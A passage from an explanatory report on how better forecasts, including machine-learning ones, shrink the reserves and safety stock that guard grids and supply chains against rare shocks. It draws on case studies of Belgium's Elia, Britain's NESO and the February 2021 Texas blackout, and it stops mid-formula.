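# Does better AI forecasting shrink the buffers that protect systems from rare shocks?

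## How a forecast sets the size of a buffer

The people who run power grids, supply chains and hospitals keep more capacity, stock or time than they expect to need, so that they can absorb surprises. This extra is called a buffer, or slack. A grid operator holds operating reserve, which consists of power plants, batteries or large customers that can change their output or consumption within seconds to hours. A manufacturer holds safety stock, which is inventory beyond what it expects to need before the next order arrives. A hospital keeps some staffed beds empty on ordinary days. Buffers cost money every day, including the many days when nobody uses them.

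Operators used to set the size of many buffers by simple rules, such as a fixed number of megawatts or days of stock. Increasingly, they calculate the size from a forecast's past errors, so a better forecast means a smaller buffer. The question is whether the smaller buffer leaves the system more exposed to rare shocks.

Better forecasts could reduce protection through erosion or increase it through reallocation. Erosion occurs when an operator trims a buffer to fit smaller forecast errors and loses the cover it also gave against events the forecast had never dealt with. Reallocation occurs when an operator uses a good forecast to distinguish calm periods from risky ones and moves buffer from the calm to the risky. This can improve protection, perhaps with less buffer in total.

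*Contagious disruptions and complexity traps in economic development* (2017) models an economy in which producers keep smaller buffers when their suppliers almost always deliver, and drop them altogether when deliveries are near-perfectly reliable. Disruptions then spread from firm to firm. These producers respond to reliable suppliers rather than accurate forecasts, so the model supports the idea that better forecasts erode buffers, but only by analogy. The same is true of *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (2026), which models large economies that collapse once inventories fall below a critical level.

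### From forecast error to buffer

A forecast error is the difference between what happened and what the forecast predicted. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, adds that the definition must specify both when the forecast was made and how far ahead it was for, because errors are usually larger for forecasts further ahead. The usual measure of how widely errors spread is their standard deviation, σ. If the errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve centered on zero, about two thirds of them fall within one σ of zero.

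The textbook chapter *Choice under uncertainty* gives the example of a baker who forecasts demand for 500 bagels, with a standard deviation of 80. Baking 500 would meet the whole day's demand only half the time. To meet it on 93% of days, the baker would need to bake about 618, which is the 93% quantile, the value that demand falls below 93% of the time. The extra 118 bagels are the buffer, and 93% is the coverage target, the share of periods in which the buffer should suffice. The baker calculates this target from the 10 cents lost on each unsold bagel and the $1.40 of profit lost on each missing one: 1.40 ÷ (1.40 + 0.10) is about 93%. The target is therefore based on the cost of ordinary shortages and doesn't account for shortages that cost far more on very bad days.

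The standard rule puts these pieces together:

buffer = z × σ × √L

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error in one period, and L is the lead time, the number of periods before a new order or other correction can take effect. The factor z is the number of standard deviations needed to meet the coverage target. For a buffer against errors in one direction, z is about 2.05 for a 98% target, 2.33 for 99% and 3.09 for 99.9%. The square root appears because the variances (squared standard deviations) of independent errors add up. Over four weeks, the variance is four times the weekly figure, so the standard deviation is twice as large.

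*Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors* (Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña, 2026) examines a consumer-goods manufacturer that uses this rule to compute its safety stock, then converts the result into days of cover. The rule needs errors that average zero, are independent from week to week, and have the same spread every week. Reading a percentage off z also requires the errors to follow something close to a normal curve. Among 153 of the company's products, about half had strongly correlated errors, so one week of underestimated demand tended to follow another. For 47%, the spread of the errors changed with the volume of the forecast, and for 31%, a statistical test rejected the normal curve.

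Among products whose forecast errors had a strong positive correlation from one week to the next, that correlation averaged 0.35. If it fades geometrically as the weeks get further apart, the spread of total error over a four-week lead time is about 29% wider than the square-root rule implies. A planner can measure the extra spread from the same record and correct for it.

### What machine-learning forecasts change

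Machine learning can make σ smaller by finding patterns in weather, prices or past demand that older methods missed. It can also replace the single σ with one that varies by day or hour. *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift* (Costilla-Enriquez, Weng and Ortega-Vazquez, 2026) tests a system of this kind on data from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. The model combines many small decision trees to predict the 5% and 95% quantiles of the next day's error for each hour, using the calendar and forecasts of demand, wind and solar power. Those two numbers become the downward and upward reserves. Such a model doesn't need a normal curve or a formula with z, but it still learns the spread of errors from past errors.

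### A worked example

With a 99% target, a lead time of one period and normally distributed errors, the rule gives a buffer of 233 units when σ = 100. If a better forecast lowers σ to 70, the buffer falls to 163. The calculated risk of running out is 1% in both cases, so a manager who watches only that figure would not notice the change.

Now suppose a shock of a kind absent from the error record adds 200 units to demand, on top of the ordinary error. The 233-unit buffer has 33 units left to cover ordinary error, so it holds about 63% of the time. The 163-unit buffer is already 37 units short, so it holds only if demand without the shock would have been at least 37 units below the forecast, which happens about 30% of the time.

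| Forecast and buffer | Calculated risk of running out | Chance of holding against the 200-unit shock |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 100, buffer 233 | 1% | 63% |
| σ = 70, buffer cut to 163 | 1% | 30% |
| σ = 70, buffer kept at 233 | under 0.1% | 68% |

In the last row, the forecast is better but the buffer is unchanged. Protection against the unrecorded shock improves a little, because less ordinary forecast error adds to it. The loss of protection therefore comes entirely from cutting the buffer.

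*Beyond recency and magnitude* (Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña, 2026), an earlier paper on the same manufacturer, presents a similar cut as a benefit. From 2021 to 2024, forecast errors moved closer to zero or became less spread out for about 90% of the company's products, and did both for 61%. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues credit learning in the company's forecasting process in general, not machine learning in particular. They then devised a filter that removes untypical errors from the record before the company calculates σ, so that better forecasting reduces stock sooner. In a simulation of 2025, the filter met the 98% service target with 5.1% to 22.6% less stock than four methods that used longer or differently weighted histories, but only 0.2% less than the company's own practice of using just the latest year of errors. A one-year record is therefore probably enough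 to turn better forecasts into smaller buffers without a filter.

### Errors the record shows and errors it does not

The example depends on distinguishing two kinds of error. Estimated error is the kind whose size and frequency an analyst can work out from the forecast's past record. Unknown model error comes from events or causes absent from that record, so the analyst can't use the data to assign it a probability.

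Forecast errors are often larger than the calculation allows for. In *Prediction intervals too narrow*, on R-bloggers (2014), the statistician Rob Hyndman recalled tests from 2002 in which ranges meant to contain 95% of outcomes held only 71% to 87%. Such ranges account for random noise but not for uncertainty about the model's parameters, the choice of model, or whether the future will continue the past. Newer methods have done better, and *Choice under uncertainty* notes that the ranges in the M5 forecasting competition reached their intended coverage. But in the Texas test of Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues, the machine-learning reserves aimed at 90% coverage and reached 85.8% over 2024 and 2025, even with monthly retraining. In 9.3% of hours, against an intended 5%, the demand left over after wind and solar exceeded its forecast by more than the upward reserve. Adjusting the reserve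 in response to recent misses brought coverage back to about 90% but required roughly 14% more reserve. Operators can detect and correct this kind of failure because the misses are frequent enough to count.

Rare failures are much harder to count. In *Beyond recency and magnitude*, Fernández-Palacios and colleagues calculate that checking a 98% service level to within two percentage points takes 188 replenishment cycles, or three to four years of data. For a 99.9% target and a margin of a tenth of a percentage point, the same formula gives about 3,800 cycles. If the cycles are weekly, that is more than seventy years, and both the products and the forecasting method would change in that time.

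Analysts also remove events from the record on purpose. Both papers on the manufacturer leave out 2020. At the peak of disruption that spring, according to an industry benchmark they cite, extreme forecast errors affected almost half of all volume. Excluding the year is sensible for ordinary weeks, since one abnormal year would inflate σ for every year after it. But the calculation then omits errors that did happen, so the 98% target applies only to years without a pandemic. In the later paper, Fernández-Palacios and colleagues also rejected some of the curves they fitted to the errors. Those curves had such long tails that meeting the target would have required stock far beyond anything in the observed errors, and they considered the curves unsupported by the data. A business can defend that choice, but it means that the largest errors on record help limit how large a surprise the stock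 can cover.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general form of the problem. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the bad event and A for the soundness of the argument:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe follows if it is, the true figure is just over one in a million. They consider the objection that extra uncertainty might equally well lower the estimate, and reply that when the calculated risk is already extremely low, practically any alternative is higher.

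The more demanding the target for a buffer, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from shocks outside the record. Suppose, for illustration, that the unrecorded 200-unit shock arrives in one period out of a hundred. With a 99% target, the true risk of running out is about 1.4% for σ = 100 and 1.7% for σ = 70, neither far from the calculated 1%. With a 99.9% target, the buffers are larger, at 309 and 216 units, but the true risks are about 0.24% and 0.51%, against a calculated 0.1%. Raising z would enlarge the buffer, but the record can't be used to work out how much to raise it, so the usual remedies, such as a fixed minimum reserve, are set separately from the formula.

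### When moving the buffer helps

Reallocation depends on σ varying. *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves* (Costilla-Enriquez, Ortega-Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed reserve with one that follows the day's conditions, using synthetic data modelled on the New York grid. The varying reserve generally met a 90% target with less volume, though it fell slightly short in two of eleven zones. The test days came from the same synthetic year as the training days, so the result is evidence about variation within a year but little evidence about a year unlike it. In the Texas study, which used real data from later years, adjusting reserves separately for each hour narrowed the range of hourly miss rates from 2.5–8.7% to 3.7–5.6% and required 2.3% more reserve.

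The gain depends on predicting the spread itself accurately. *Dynamic Dimensioning of Frequency Containment Reserves* (2024), a study of the Nordic grid, found that varying the reserves worked better than holding a constant amount only when errors in the predicted hourly σ were below about 25–30%. At the consumer-goods manufacturer, tying each product's stock more closely to its forecast volume made no significant difference on average. It improved service mainly for products whose forecast errors varied strongly with volume.

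Suppose half of all days are calm, with σ = 50, and half are risky, with σ = 150. A constant buffer needs about 308 units to hold on 99% of days. With a forecast that tells the days apart, the buffer can be 116 units on calm days and 349 on risky ones. This keeps overall coverage at 99% and cuts the average buffer by a quarter, to 233 units, while giving risky days more protection. If the unrecorded shock of 200 units then hits, switching from the constant buffer to the varying one raises the chance of holding from 76% to 84% on a risky day, but lowers it from 98% to 5% on a calm day. The varying buffer is therefore more likely to hold against such shocks only if at least about 93% of them arrive on days the forecast already marks as risky. Winter storms may well meet this condition, but there is no particular reason to expect that software faults or factory fires would.

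### Three tests

A loss that follows a better forecast may still have other causes. Blaming erosion for it requires a yes to each of three questions:

1. Did the forecast improve?
2. Did the buffer shrink because of it?
3. Did that shrinkage worsen the harm from a rare shock?

Evidence that forecasts have improved has to come from forecasts issued before the event because, as Chatfield explains, a model fits the data that shaped it better than it predicts new data. A buffer that shrinks as forecasts improve proves little about the effect of the forecasts, since organisations also cut buffers to save money or lose them when a plant closes. Showing that the forecast caused the cut requires a link between the two, such as a sizing rule that contains σ or a written decision that cites the forecast.

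Whether the smaller buffer made the harm worse than the old one would have depends on the size of the shock. Against a shock of 50 units, the old 233-unit buffer holds with a probability of 97% and the smaller 163-unit buffer with 95%, so the cut hardly matters. Against a shock of 500 units, both almost certainly fail, but the average shortfall is 337 units with the smaller buffer instead of 267. Coverage figures measure only how often a buffer fails, so a fair comparison also has to include the size of the shortfall.

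## Power reserves sized each day by machine learning in Belgium and Britain

Electricity generation and consumption have to match at every moment. A mismatch moves the grid's frequency away from 50 hertz, the level European operators try to maintain, and a large deviation can cut off customers or black out the grid. Power companies and traders are responsible for balancing what they produce, buy and sell. The grid operator uses operating reserve to correct any remaining imbalance. Upward reserve (extra generation or reduced consumption) covers a shortage, and downward reserve covers a surplus.

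When supply and demand on Belgium's grid fall out of balance, a reserve spread across continental Europe responds first, within about 30 seconds, to stop the frequency from moving further. Automatic reserve then returns the frequency to normal over a few minutes, and control-room staff call on manual reserve if a large imbalance lasts. Elia, the Belgian grid operator, now calculates one combined requirement for automatic and manual reserve every day.

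### One requirement for the whole year

Elia used to set its reserve requirement once a year. *Dynamic dimensioning approach for operating reserves* (De Vos, Stevens and colleagues, 2019) describes that method and tests a daily replacement. Elia funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

Under the yearly method, Elia took a record of past imbalances and removed periods when power plants had failed. It scaled up the wind and solar errors to match the capacity it expected in the coming year, and simulated plant failures separately. The requirement was the volume needed to cover 99.9% of the combined imbalances, or the largest single failure on the grid if that was bigger. For 2018, the requirement was 1,190 MW of upward reserve in every hour of the year.

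Elia sized its reserve for extreme conditions, such as forecast errors at offshore wind farms on very windy days, so it held enough for a windy day even on still days. De Vos and colleagues call this oversizing, and the reserve was larger than needed for the errors they measured. But the spare reserve on a still day also covers shocks unrelated to wind.

The yearly method also assumed improvements that had not happened yet. In Elia's data, market players became about 4.5% better each year at limiting their own imbalances, and the calculation projected this trend forward. It gave an upward requirement of 1,417 MW for 2020. Without further improvement, the requirement would have been 1,564 MW, so the assumption lowered it by 147 MW, more than twice the reduction from switching to daily sizing in the same study.

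### How the daily calculation works

The daily method estimates the risk of imbalance from the conditions forecast for the next day:

1. Elia collects the day-ahead forecasts of wind, solar power, demand and weather, along with the time of day.
2. An algorithm finds past periods with similar conditions. One version, k-means, sorts the record into clusters in advance and picks the cluster closest to tomorrow's conditions. Another, k-nearest neighbours, searches the whole record for the k most similar periods. The imbalances in the selected periods give a probability distribution for tomorrow's forecast and market errors.
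3. A simulation of hundreds of years gives a second distribution, for sudden outages. It uses the plants due to run tomorrow, with a failure probability, a size and a duration for each. A plant that is down for maintenance can't fail, so it drops out. The simulation also includes Nemo Link, a cable of about 1,000 MW between Belgium and Britain.
4. Elia combines the two distributions by convolution, which adds up every way in which an error and an outage could produce the same total shortage.
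5. The requirement is the 99.9% quantile of the result, subject to the largest-loss floor, a minimum equal to the biggest single failure on the grid.

If g(e) is the probability of a forecast error of size e, and h(o) the probability of an outage of size o, the probability of a total shortage s is

f(s) = Σₑ g(e) × h(s − e)

De Vos and colleagues simulate outages separately because a few years of data contain too few of them. The calculation therefore covers some shocks missing from the recent record, but only those that someone thought to include.

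The simulation assumes that plants fail independently. Elia's more recent rules assume 1.6 failures a year for each nuclear unit, with each failure affecting the balance for eight hours. At that rate, any two of the five large nuclear units Belgium had at the time of the study would be out together about once in 21 years. A shared cause could make simultaneous failures far more common, as when generators disconnected one after another in the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

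### What the proof of concept found

De Vos and colleagues trained the algorithms on data from 2015 and the first half of 2016, then tested them on the following twelve months. They rescaled the data to represent the Belgian grid expected in 2020.

| Requirement (MW) | Yearly method | k-means | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward, average | 1,417 | 1,365 | 1,353 |
| Upward, highest | 1,417 | 1,616 | 1,616 |
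| Upward, lowest | 1,417 | 1,270 | 1,208 |
| Downward, average | 1,251 | 1,204 | 1,205 |
| Downward, highest | 1,251 | 1,593 | 1,693 |
| Downward, lowest | 1,251 | 794 | 698 |

The averages fell by only about 4%, while the requirement for individual periods moved much further in both directions. This is reallocation. To measure its effect on coverage, De Vos and colleagues compared the fifth of periods with the highest calculated need against the fifth with the lowest:

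| Coverage, yearly → daily method | Riskiest fifth | Calmest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Upward, k-means | 99.86% → 99.89% | 99.96% → 99.91% |
| Upward, nearest neighbours | 99.84% → 99.84% | 99.96% → 99.91% |
| Downward, k-means | 99.87% → 99.90% | 99.97% → 99.89% |
| Downward, nearest neighbours | 99.96% → 99.98% | 99.97% → 99.92% |

Coverage in the calmest periods fell in all four comparisons. In the riskiest periods it rose in three, by 0.02 or 0.03 percentage points. A fifth of a year is about 7,000 quarter-hours, so each gain amounts to roughly two quarter-hours. The direction is still probably right, because the advantage in risky periods grew clearly when De Vos and colleagues left out plant failures and lowered the target to 99.0%, which produces many more shortfalls to count.

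Total coverage fell from 99.93% to about 99.9%, which raised the shortfall from roughly 25 quarter-hours a year to between 35 and 39. Some of the saving therefore came from giving up coverage above the target. De Vos and colleagues estimated a modest saving of €2.5–3 million a year, compared with a procurement cost of about €70 million in 2017 and a cost of around €1 million a year to run the tool.

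The downward minimum fell to 698 MW because the calculation leaves out the sudden loss of Nemo Link when the algorithm predicts imports. Downward reserve has to cover that loss when Belgium is exporting, because the exported power then has nowhere to go. The requirement was below 1,000 MW only 2–3% of the time, but in those periods protection against the loss depended on predicting the direction of flow correctly.

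### Thirty-five quarter-hours a year

A year has 35,040 quarter-hours, so a 99.9% target allows shortfalls in about 35 of them. These are unlikely to be 35 separate events, because one plant failure that affects the balance for eight hours can cause a shortfall in 32 quarter-hours. A test year may therefore contain only a few independent events for judging the method.

Rarer shocks will probably be missing from the data altogether. A shock that occurs on average once in ten years has a 90% chance of not occurring in a given test year and an 82% chance of being absent from two years of training data. Both the old and the new method could miss their target badly for such shocks and still pass the test.

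A coverage target doesn't account for the size of shortfalls, so Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues add a second criterion that caps the expected size of the deviations the reserve fails to cover. This criterion would handle large errors in the record better, but it still requires a probability for each of them.

De Vos and colleagues found that day-ahead conditions left a significant part of the imbalance unexplained, and named a solar eclipse as the kind of unusual event the method would have to handle. Dumas, Finet and colleagues at the French operator RTE used about a year of data in *Analysis of the French system imbalance* (2025). They also had difficulty predicting the imbalance a day ahead, but could predict its extreme quantiles well enough for sizing reserves. An operator can therefore know that tomorrow is riskier than today without knowing which way the imbalance will go. But these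 quantiles describe ordinary variation within about a year, so the result can't be applied to events outside that variation.

### What Elia uses now

By late 2022, Elia was already sizing the combined requirement and its manual part every day (Elia, 2022). The December 2024 rules (Elia, 2024) set the coverage target at 99.0%, the European minimum, instead of the 99.9% used in the proof of concept. This allows up to about 350 quarter-hours of shortfall a year instead of 35, before counting the other minimums in the rules.

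The lower target changes how much the calculation protects against a large plant failure. With 1.6 failures a year of eight hours each, a nuclear unit is missing about 0.15% of the time. This is more than the 0.1% that a 99.9% target leaves uncovered, but far less than the 1% that a 99.0% target leaves. Suppose, for illustration, that the grid has one 1,000 MW plant of this kind and normally distributed forecast errors. Convolution then gives these requirements:

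| Coverage target | σ = 200 MW | σ = 140 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 905 MW | 933 MW |
| 99.0% | 477 MW | 334 MW |

At 99.9%, the requirement stays close to the size of the plant however good the forecast is. It rises slightly when σ falls, because favourable errors large enough to offset the loss of the plant become rarer. At 99.0%, the plant barely affects the requirement, and a better forecast cuts it nearly in proportion. Elia then has to cover the loss of the plant only because of the largest-loss floor.

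Elia calculates three figures for each quarter-hour of the next day and uses the highest:

- the 99.0% quantile from the machine-learning and outage calculation
- the largest-loss floor
- the volume that would have covered 99.0% of past imbalances

Elia then sets the requirement for each four-hour block to the highest requirement of any quarter-hour in it. If the machine learning fails, Elia uses simpler versions of the calculation.

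The current method draws on two years of records and combines 15 clusters with the 3,500 nearest neighbours. About 35 of 3,500 observations lie beyond the 99.0% quantile, but only three or four would lie beyond the 99.9% quantile, too few to estimate it with much confidence. The 99.0% target is easier to estimate, but it leaves more of the protection against rare events to the floor.

Elia also removes some events from the record. In a consultation described by Elia (2023), Febeliec, which represents industrial electricity users, asked for exceptional events to be filtered out so that they would not raise costs for several years. Elia agreed to exclude events such as a failure of the link between national electricity markets, but urged "utmost caution" about going further. It first wanted to check whether the algorithm could learn to recognise events that recur. Under the rules, the third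 figure still uses the unfiltered record. But 1% of two years is about 175 hours, so an exceptional event that lasted one afternoon would hardly change that figure.

The automatic part of the reserve shrank without better forecasting. Elia contracted 139 MW of it in 2018. In 2021, the regulator asked Elia to revise how it calculated the requirement because costs were high. Elia objected to trading security against cost, but agreed to count the imbalances that cancel out against those of neighbouring countries. The requirement later became a fixed 117 MW.

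On 1 October 2024, Elia began sizing its automatic reserve each day, using several hundred small decision trees to predict how much it will need. It multiplies the prediction by a correction factor based on how well it has recently kept its exchanges with neighbouring grids on schedule. Good results over the past year can lower the requirement by up to 20%, and good results over the past month by up to 20% again, so the factor can fall to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Poor results can raise it to 1.44. The energy companies' association FEBEG objected that multiplying the two figures exaggerates the real performance. Elia replied that it keeps a margin above the legal minimum and that any deterioration would feed into the next calculation. This feedback works for frequent errors, which soon show up in the results, but a year without a rare shock is weak evidence that a smaller reserve could cover one.

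In the first quarter of each year, Elia reviews the combined requirement by comparing the needs that the method calculated for the previous year with the reserves that were available. This comparison can show whether Elia had as much reserve as the method required, but not whether the method required enough. The closest outside check covers all of continental Europe. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reports in its *ALFC report 2025* that the area met its frequency target in both 2024 and 2025. Belgium is a small part of that grid, so a shortfall there could easily go unnoticed in the area-wide result.

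Elia (2026) tested whether it would have enough downward capacity to handle a large forecast error or an outage on upcoming sunny spring and summer weekends, when demand is low and solar output is high. In the worst cases it would not, and it would have to rely on last-resort measures such as emergency help from neighbouring operators and switching off small solar installations. Elia attributes the shortfall to the growth of solar power, and about 1 GW of new panels had been added in the previous year. There is no sign that better forecasting caused this gap in protection.

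### How firm is the largest-loss floor?

Much of Belgium's protection against sudden failures therefore depends on the floor. *Electrical Reserve Sizing*, a 2026 thesis by Colpani at the Politecnico di Milano, shows how much a floor can matter. Colpani applied eight sizing methods to the same Belgian data for 2024, grouped into 51 typical operating conditions. For each condition, Colpani simulated plant failures, forecast errors and rapid changes in demand together over the equivalent of 192 years.

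The methods differed most clearly in primary reserve, the layer that responds first. Those that set the largest loss as a minimum required 1,013 MW, the size of the largest nuclear unit, in all conditions. Those that used the 99% quantile without that minimum required between 398 and 802 MW, averaging 526 MW. The minimum roughly doubled the average requirement, even among methods that shared the same simulation and coverage target.

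The reason is again that large plants seldom fail. In Colpani's simulation each failure lasts 30 minutes, so a plant would have to fail about 175 times a year to be missing 1% of the time. A reserve sized to the 99% quantile can therefore easily be too small to cover the loss of a large plant. If the largest unit failed, a reserve of 526 MW would be 487 MW short.

Colpani treated Belgium as an isolated grid, so these volumes don't reflect the country's actual needs. Belgium's actual share of Europe's common primary reserve was 81 MW in 2018. The comparison is still useful because it holds everything else constant, so the gap comes from the choice of which risks the reserve should cover. Colpani also found that fixed floors tend to require too much reserve when demand is low and may require too little when demand and renewable output are both high.

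A floor also depends on what the operator counts as a single failure. Elia's *Balancing Report* (2020) puts the largest loss for 2018 at 1,143 MW, the size of the offshore wind fleet. In the same year Elia did a study to justify leaving offshore storms out of the definition, and the 2024 rules exclude them. Under the old definition, the 2,205 MW of offshore wind that De Vos and colleagues expected by 2020 would have roughly doubled the floor. Wind farms may not all shut down at once in a storm, and the daily calculation already raises upward reserve when strong wind is forecast. The rules also let Elia call on extra capacity when an event threatens to exhaust the reserve. Even so, the new definition changed the floor by about 1,000 MW, compared with the 52–64 MW saved by daily sizing.

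Elia's floor also depends partly on forecasts. It is based on the largest plant expected to be available and the flow expected on the Nemo Link cable, which a machine-learning model predicts from forecasts of demand, wind and solar power. If the predicted flow is below 50 MW, Elia covers the loss of the cable in both directions. If the model predicts imports of 50 MW or more and the cable exports instead, the downward floor does not cover the loss of those exports.

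### Keeping a minimum in calm hours

Data from the Nordic grid can be used to compare reallocation with and without a minimum. The grid's operators buy a constant 600 MW of the fast reserve that handles normal fluctuations, and aim to keep the frequency between 49.9 and 50.1 hertz about 98% of the time. *Dynamic Dimensioning of Frequency Containment Reserves* used a year of frequency measurements to simulate three alternatives. The last column covers the hours when the frequency was least volatile.

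| Policy | Reserve over the year | Time outside the band | Time outside the band, calmest hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve follows volatility | unchanged | −37% | +654% |
| Same, scaled down | −14% | −1% | +1,423% |
| Minimum of 600 MW, doubled in volatile hours | +8% | −36% | unchanged |

The increases during calm hours are proportionally large but start from a tiny base, so they barely affect the yearly total. They matter more for unrecorded shocks, which may occur in any hour. Keeping the 600 MW minimum achieves almost the same improvement without reducing the reserve in calm hours, but requires 8% more volume.

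These figures assume that the operators can predict each hour's volatility accurately. The model also treats disturbances as continuous random fluctuations, with no sudden plant failures. The Nordic operators hold a separate 1,450 MW reserve for their largest loss, and this reserve stays fixed in all three simulations. The study therefore supports moving the reserve for everyday fluctuations but does not test moving the reserve for large failures.

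### Britain's reserve tool

Britain's operator, then called National Grid ESO and now NESO, used to recalculate its reserve levels twice a year, when the clocks changed. Its *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2023) describes a tool that recommends reserve levels from current data and forecasts. The developers combined errors in solar, wind and demand forecasts with power plants' deviations from their plans. They removed sudden plant failures from the data, so the tool is not designed to set the reserve needed to cover the loss of a large plant.

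In tests, the tool recommended 380 MW less upward reserve than the existing method and performed equally for downward reserve. NESO's *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs* reports an average reduction of about 300 MW per settlement period, the half-hour unit of the British market. According to National Grid ESO, the recommendations also followed its chosen level of risk more closely from one period to the next. But it published no shortfall counts for calm and risky periods with that claim, so the evidence for reallocation is weaker than in Belgium.

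In Britain, the link between better forecasts and smaller buffers is unusually explicit. National Grid ESO wrote that "an improved demand forecast should lower the reserves held", and NESO hoped better solar forecasts would allow further cuts. But in NESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting*, the operator expected reserves to keep growing without new methods, because of additional cables to other countries and more weather-dependent generation. Total reserves could therefore stay the same or rise even if the new method holds less than the old one would have.

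NESO planned to run the tool alongside the old method for up to a year before relying on it, and the project ended in March 2024. In a later description of a regional version, NESO wrote that the national model had "delivered savings of hundreds of megawatts" per settlement period compared with the "previous national methodology". This wording strongly suggests that the tool went into use, although NESO gives no starting date.

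In June 2026, NESO increased a different buffer, a fast-response product called Dynamic Containment. NESO's *Operational Transparency Forum* (2026) reported a growing number of unexpected changes in power flows that were pushing the frequency outside its operating range of 49.8–50.2 hertz. From 17 June, the operator bought about 200–400 MW more of the product while it continued to look for the cause, and said that it might change the amount again as it monitored the swings. The announcement mentioned neither the reserve tool nor any reduction in reserves, so the swings are not evidence that the tool has eroded reserves.

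## Texas in February 2021 and the winter storms since

Operating reserve covers imbalances that last from seconds to hours. Planners also need to know, months ahead, whether a grid will have enough power plants to get through the coldest days of winter. Their usual measure is the planning reserve margin:

margin = (expected available capacity − expected peak demand) ÷ expected peak demand

Expected peak demand is normally a middle estimate, with even odds that the true peak will be higher. Planners subtract the demand that some customers have agreed to give up when supply is short. They count wind farms at only a fraction of their full size. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, gave these figures for Texas in its *Winter Reliability Assessment* for 2020–21:

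| | Winter 2019–20 | Winter 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected peak demand | 62,257 MW | 57,699 MW |
| Same, less agreed reductions | 59,572 MW | 54,935 MW |
| Expected capacity | 80,982 MW | 82,284 MW |
| Planning reserve margin | 35.9% | 49.8% |

The reference level for Texas was 13.75%, so the grid seemed to have capacity to spare. Most of the increase in the margin came from the lower demand forecast. With the previous winter's demand figure, the new capacity would have raised the margin only to 38.1%.

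In February 2021 Winter Storm Uri brought days of extreme cold, and ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had to cut off up to 20,000 MW of demand over nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power and at least 210 died, most of them from causes connected to the outages, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a report by NERC and the federal energy regulator, FERC. Two neighbouring operators, SPP on the Great Plains and MISO in the Midwest and South, also had to cut off customers, though they had gone into the winter with margins of 59.1% and 48.8%.

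### How ERCOT built its extreme case

A margin describes one expected peak hour, so planners also work out what would be left if conditions were worse. ERCOT (2020) published four such cases for the winter, starting from 82,513 MW of capacity:

| Case | Demand (MW) | Plants out (MW) | Lost wind (MW) | Capacity left (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected peak | 57,699 | 8,616 | 0 | 16,198 |
| Expected peak, very low wind | 57,699 | 8,616 | 5,279 | 10,919 |
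| Extreme peak, typical outages | 67,208 | 9,413 | 0 | 5,892 |
| Extreme peak, extreme outages | 67,208 | 13,953 | 0 | 1,352 |

ERCOT treats less than 2,300 MW as a sign that it may have to declare an emergency, and the last case was below that level. None of the cases combined extreme demand and extreme outages with low wind. FERC and NERC calculated that this combination would have shown a deficit of 3,927 MW.

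ERCOT based its extreme demand figure on the weather of winter 2011 and adjusted the figure for economic growth. Its extreme outage figure came mainly from the 95th percentile of unplanned outages on weekday mornings in the three winters from 2017–18 to 2019–20. Those winters had roughly 190 weekday mornings, so "extreme" meant about the tenth-worst morning. ERCOT then added the fuel-related outages at north Texas plants on one cold day in January 2018.

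In effect, ERCOT combined the demand of a very cold winter with the outages of milder ones. The cold of February 2011 had also knocked out power plants and forced operators in the region to cut off customers, but those outages were too old for the three-year record. By adding fuel outages, ERCOT made a small allowance for the link between cold and plant failures.

MISO used a harsher rule, assuming the highest outages in five years rather than a percentile. Combined with extreme demand, that assumption gave a projected deficit of 5,591 MW for the same winter. MISO still considered its resources likely to be adequate, so a more pessimistic calculation doesn't necessarily lead to a larger buffer.

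### What failed

| | ERCOT's extreme case | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 67,208 MW | 76,819 MW, estimated without the cuts |
| Capacity out | 13,953 MW | 34,000 MW, average over two days |

Demand exceeded the extreme case by about 9,600 MW, and outages exceeded it by about 20,000 MW. The comparison is rough because one figure is a peak and the other is an average, but outages clearly account for most of the gap.

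FERC and NERC traced the outages to the cold. From about 7 February, gas wells began to freeze or lose power, and some producers shut wells to protect them. Freezing rain iced up wind turbines. By 17 February, gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana had fallen to less than half its January average. Households meanwhile needed more gas for heating, and many power plants had contracts that did not guarantee them fuel or pipeline space. When operators cut power to save the grid, they also cut it to some of the gas facilities that supplied power plants.

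Across Texas and the neighbouring areas, 1,045 generating units had 4,124 outages, reductions in output or failed starts. Freezing equipment caused 44% of these and fuel problems 31%. Mechanical and electrical faults, which also became more common as the temperature fell, caused 21%. Gas plants made up 58% of the affected units and wind farms 27%. In 81% of the freezing failures, the temperature was still above the minimum the unit was supposedly designed for. ERCOT's count of available capacity therefore included plants that were unreliable in the weather that produces the highest winter demand.

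In the early hours of 15 February, generating units failed faster than ERCOT could reduce demand. The grid's frequency fell below a threshold and stayed there for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine, about 17,000 MW more generation would have disconnected automatically, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. ERCOT could import only slightly more than 1,000 MW, while MISO, which belongs to the much larger eastern grid, received nearly 13,000 MW from neighbours with milder weather. MISO's connections to those neighbours probably protected it more than its planning margin did.

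### Why a shared cause matters so much

Suppose a grid has n plants of equal capacity c, each with a probability p of being out. If ρ is the correlation between any two plants' failures, the standard deviation of the total outage is

σ = c × √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

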